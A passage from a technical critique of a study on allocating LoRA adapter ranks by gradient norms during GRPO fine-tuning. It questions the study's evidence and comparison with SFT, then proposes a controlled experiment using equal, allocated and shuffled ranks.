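Only layer 1 is far off. Under the same rule, the ratio between the largest and smallest share should rise to 2.17 × √(40/20), or 3.07, close to the measured 3.00. Sawant rejected the objection that larger adapters just have larger gradients, because the effect also appears among query matrices alone, which are all the same size. But their adapters still differ in rank, so this check doesn't remove the effect of adapter size.

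If a developer repeatedly measured gradients and reassigned ranks, the ranks would settle in proportion to the square of the original shares, with the highest about 4.7 times the lowest. Dividing each layer's gradient norm by √r before comparing layers would remove most of the distortion. Sawant's practical warning still holds for the raw measurement, since profiles taken at different sets of ranks can't be compared directly.

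### Whether SFT gradients are more concentrated

Sawant attributes the failure to GRPO spreading its gradient more evenly than SFT does. In the equal-rank run, the top 30% of layers had 35.7% of the gradient, and this profile was stable, with a correlation of 0.96 between the first and last 250 steps. The gradient was also fairly even across module types. The attention adapters had 52.2% of it and the MLP adapters 47.8%, with the largest share in the up projections (21.7%) and the smallest in the down projections (8.9%).

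For SFT, he cites Shi and colleagues for the claim that the top 30% of layers carry more than 80% of the gradient. Their method, ILA, ranks individual matrices by learned masks, not layers by gradient size, so it can't produce such a figure. Their closest result is that training the top 30% of Mistral-7B's matrices was enough, which doesn't show how much gradient the other 70% received.

The contrast between SFT and GRPO is therefore untested, and Sawant acknowledges that he ran no SFT baseline of his own. Measuring both on the same model and data, with equal ranks, would test it and take little compute.

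### A fair comparison with equal ranks

None of these studies combines all the controls needed to show that an unequal allocation is worth using. A developer who wants to find out for a particular model and dataset could run the following comparison:

1. Prepare three sets of ranks: equal, allocated by the method, and shuffled. Count trainable parameters rather than total rank, and adjust the equal ranks until the counts match.
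2. Use the same starting values for the adapters in all three, and the same rule for α. If the method includes its own initialization, apply it to the equal ranks as well.
3. Tune the learning rate separately for each set on validation data. If the best rate is at the edge of the range, extend the range.
4. Train each set with at least five seeds at its best rate, using a new shuffle for each seed.
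5. Evaluate on the full test set and compare the models problem by problem.

Shuffling ranks only between matrices of the same module type tests whether the method chose the right layers, and it leaves the parameter count unchanged. To test how the method divided rank between module types, the developer can add a run in which every matrix has the average rank for its type.

The shuffled runs make the result much easier to interpret. If allocated ranks beat both equal and shuffled ones, the probe is useful for setting ranks. If allocated and shuffled ranks do equally well, using the probe to choose layers adds nothing. If both do worse than equal ranks, the problem is probably that the ranks are unequal, perhaps because this makes layers learn at different speeds.

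Five seeds would be enough to detect a gain of 1.5 points on GSM8K, but not one of 0.5. In He and Fan's GSM8K results, the standard deviation between seeds was mostly around 1 point. At that level, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Using the full GSM8K test of 1,319 problems instead of 200 also helps, because it reduces the sampling error of a difference from about 4.5 points to 1.7.

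With four learning rates, this comes to 12 tuning runs and 15 final runs. A developer with memory to spare can try a higher equal rank first. On Llama-3.1-8B, raising the rank from 8 to 12 on every matrix adds 10.5 million parameters, or about 0.13% of the model.
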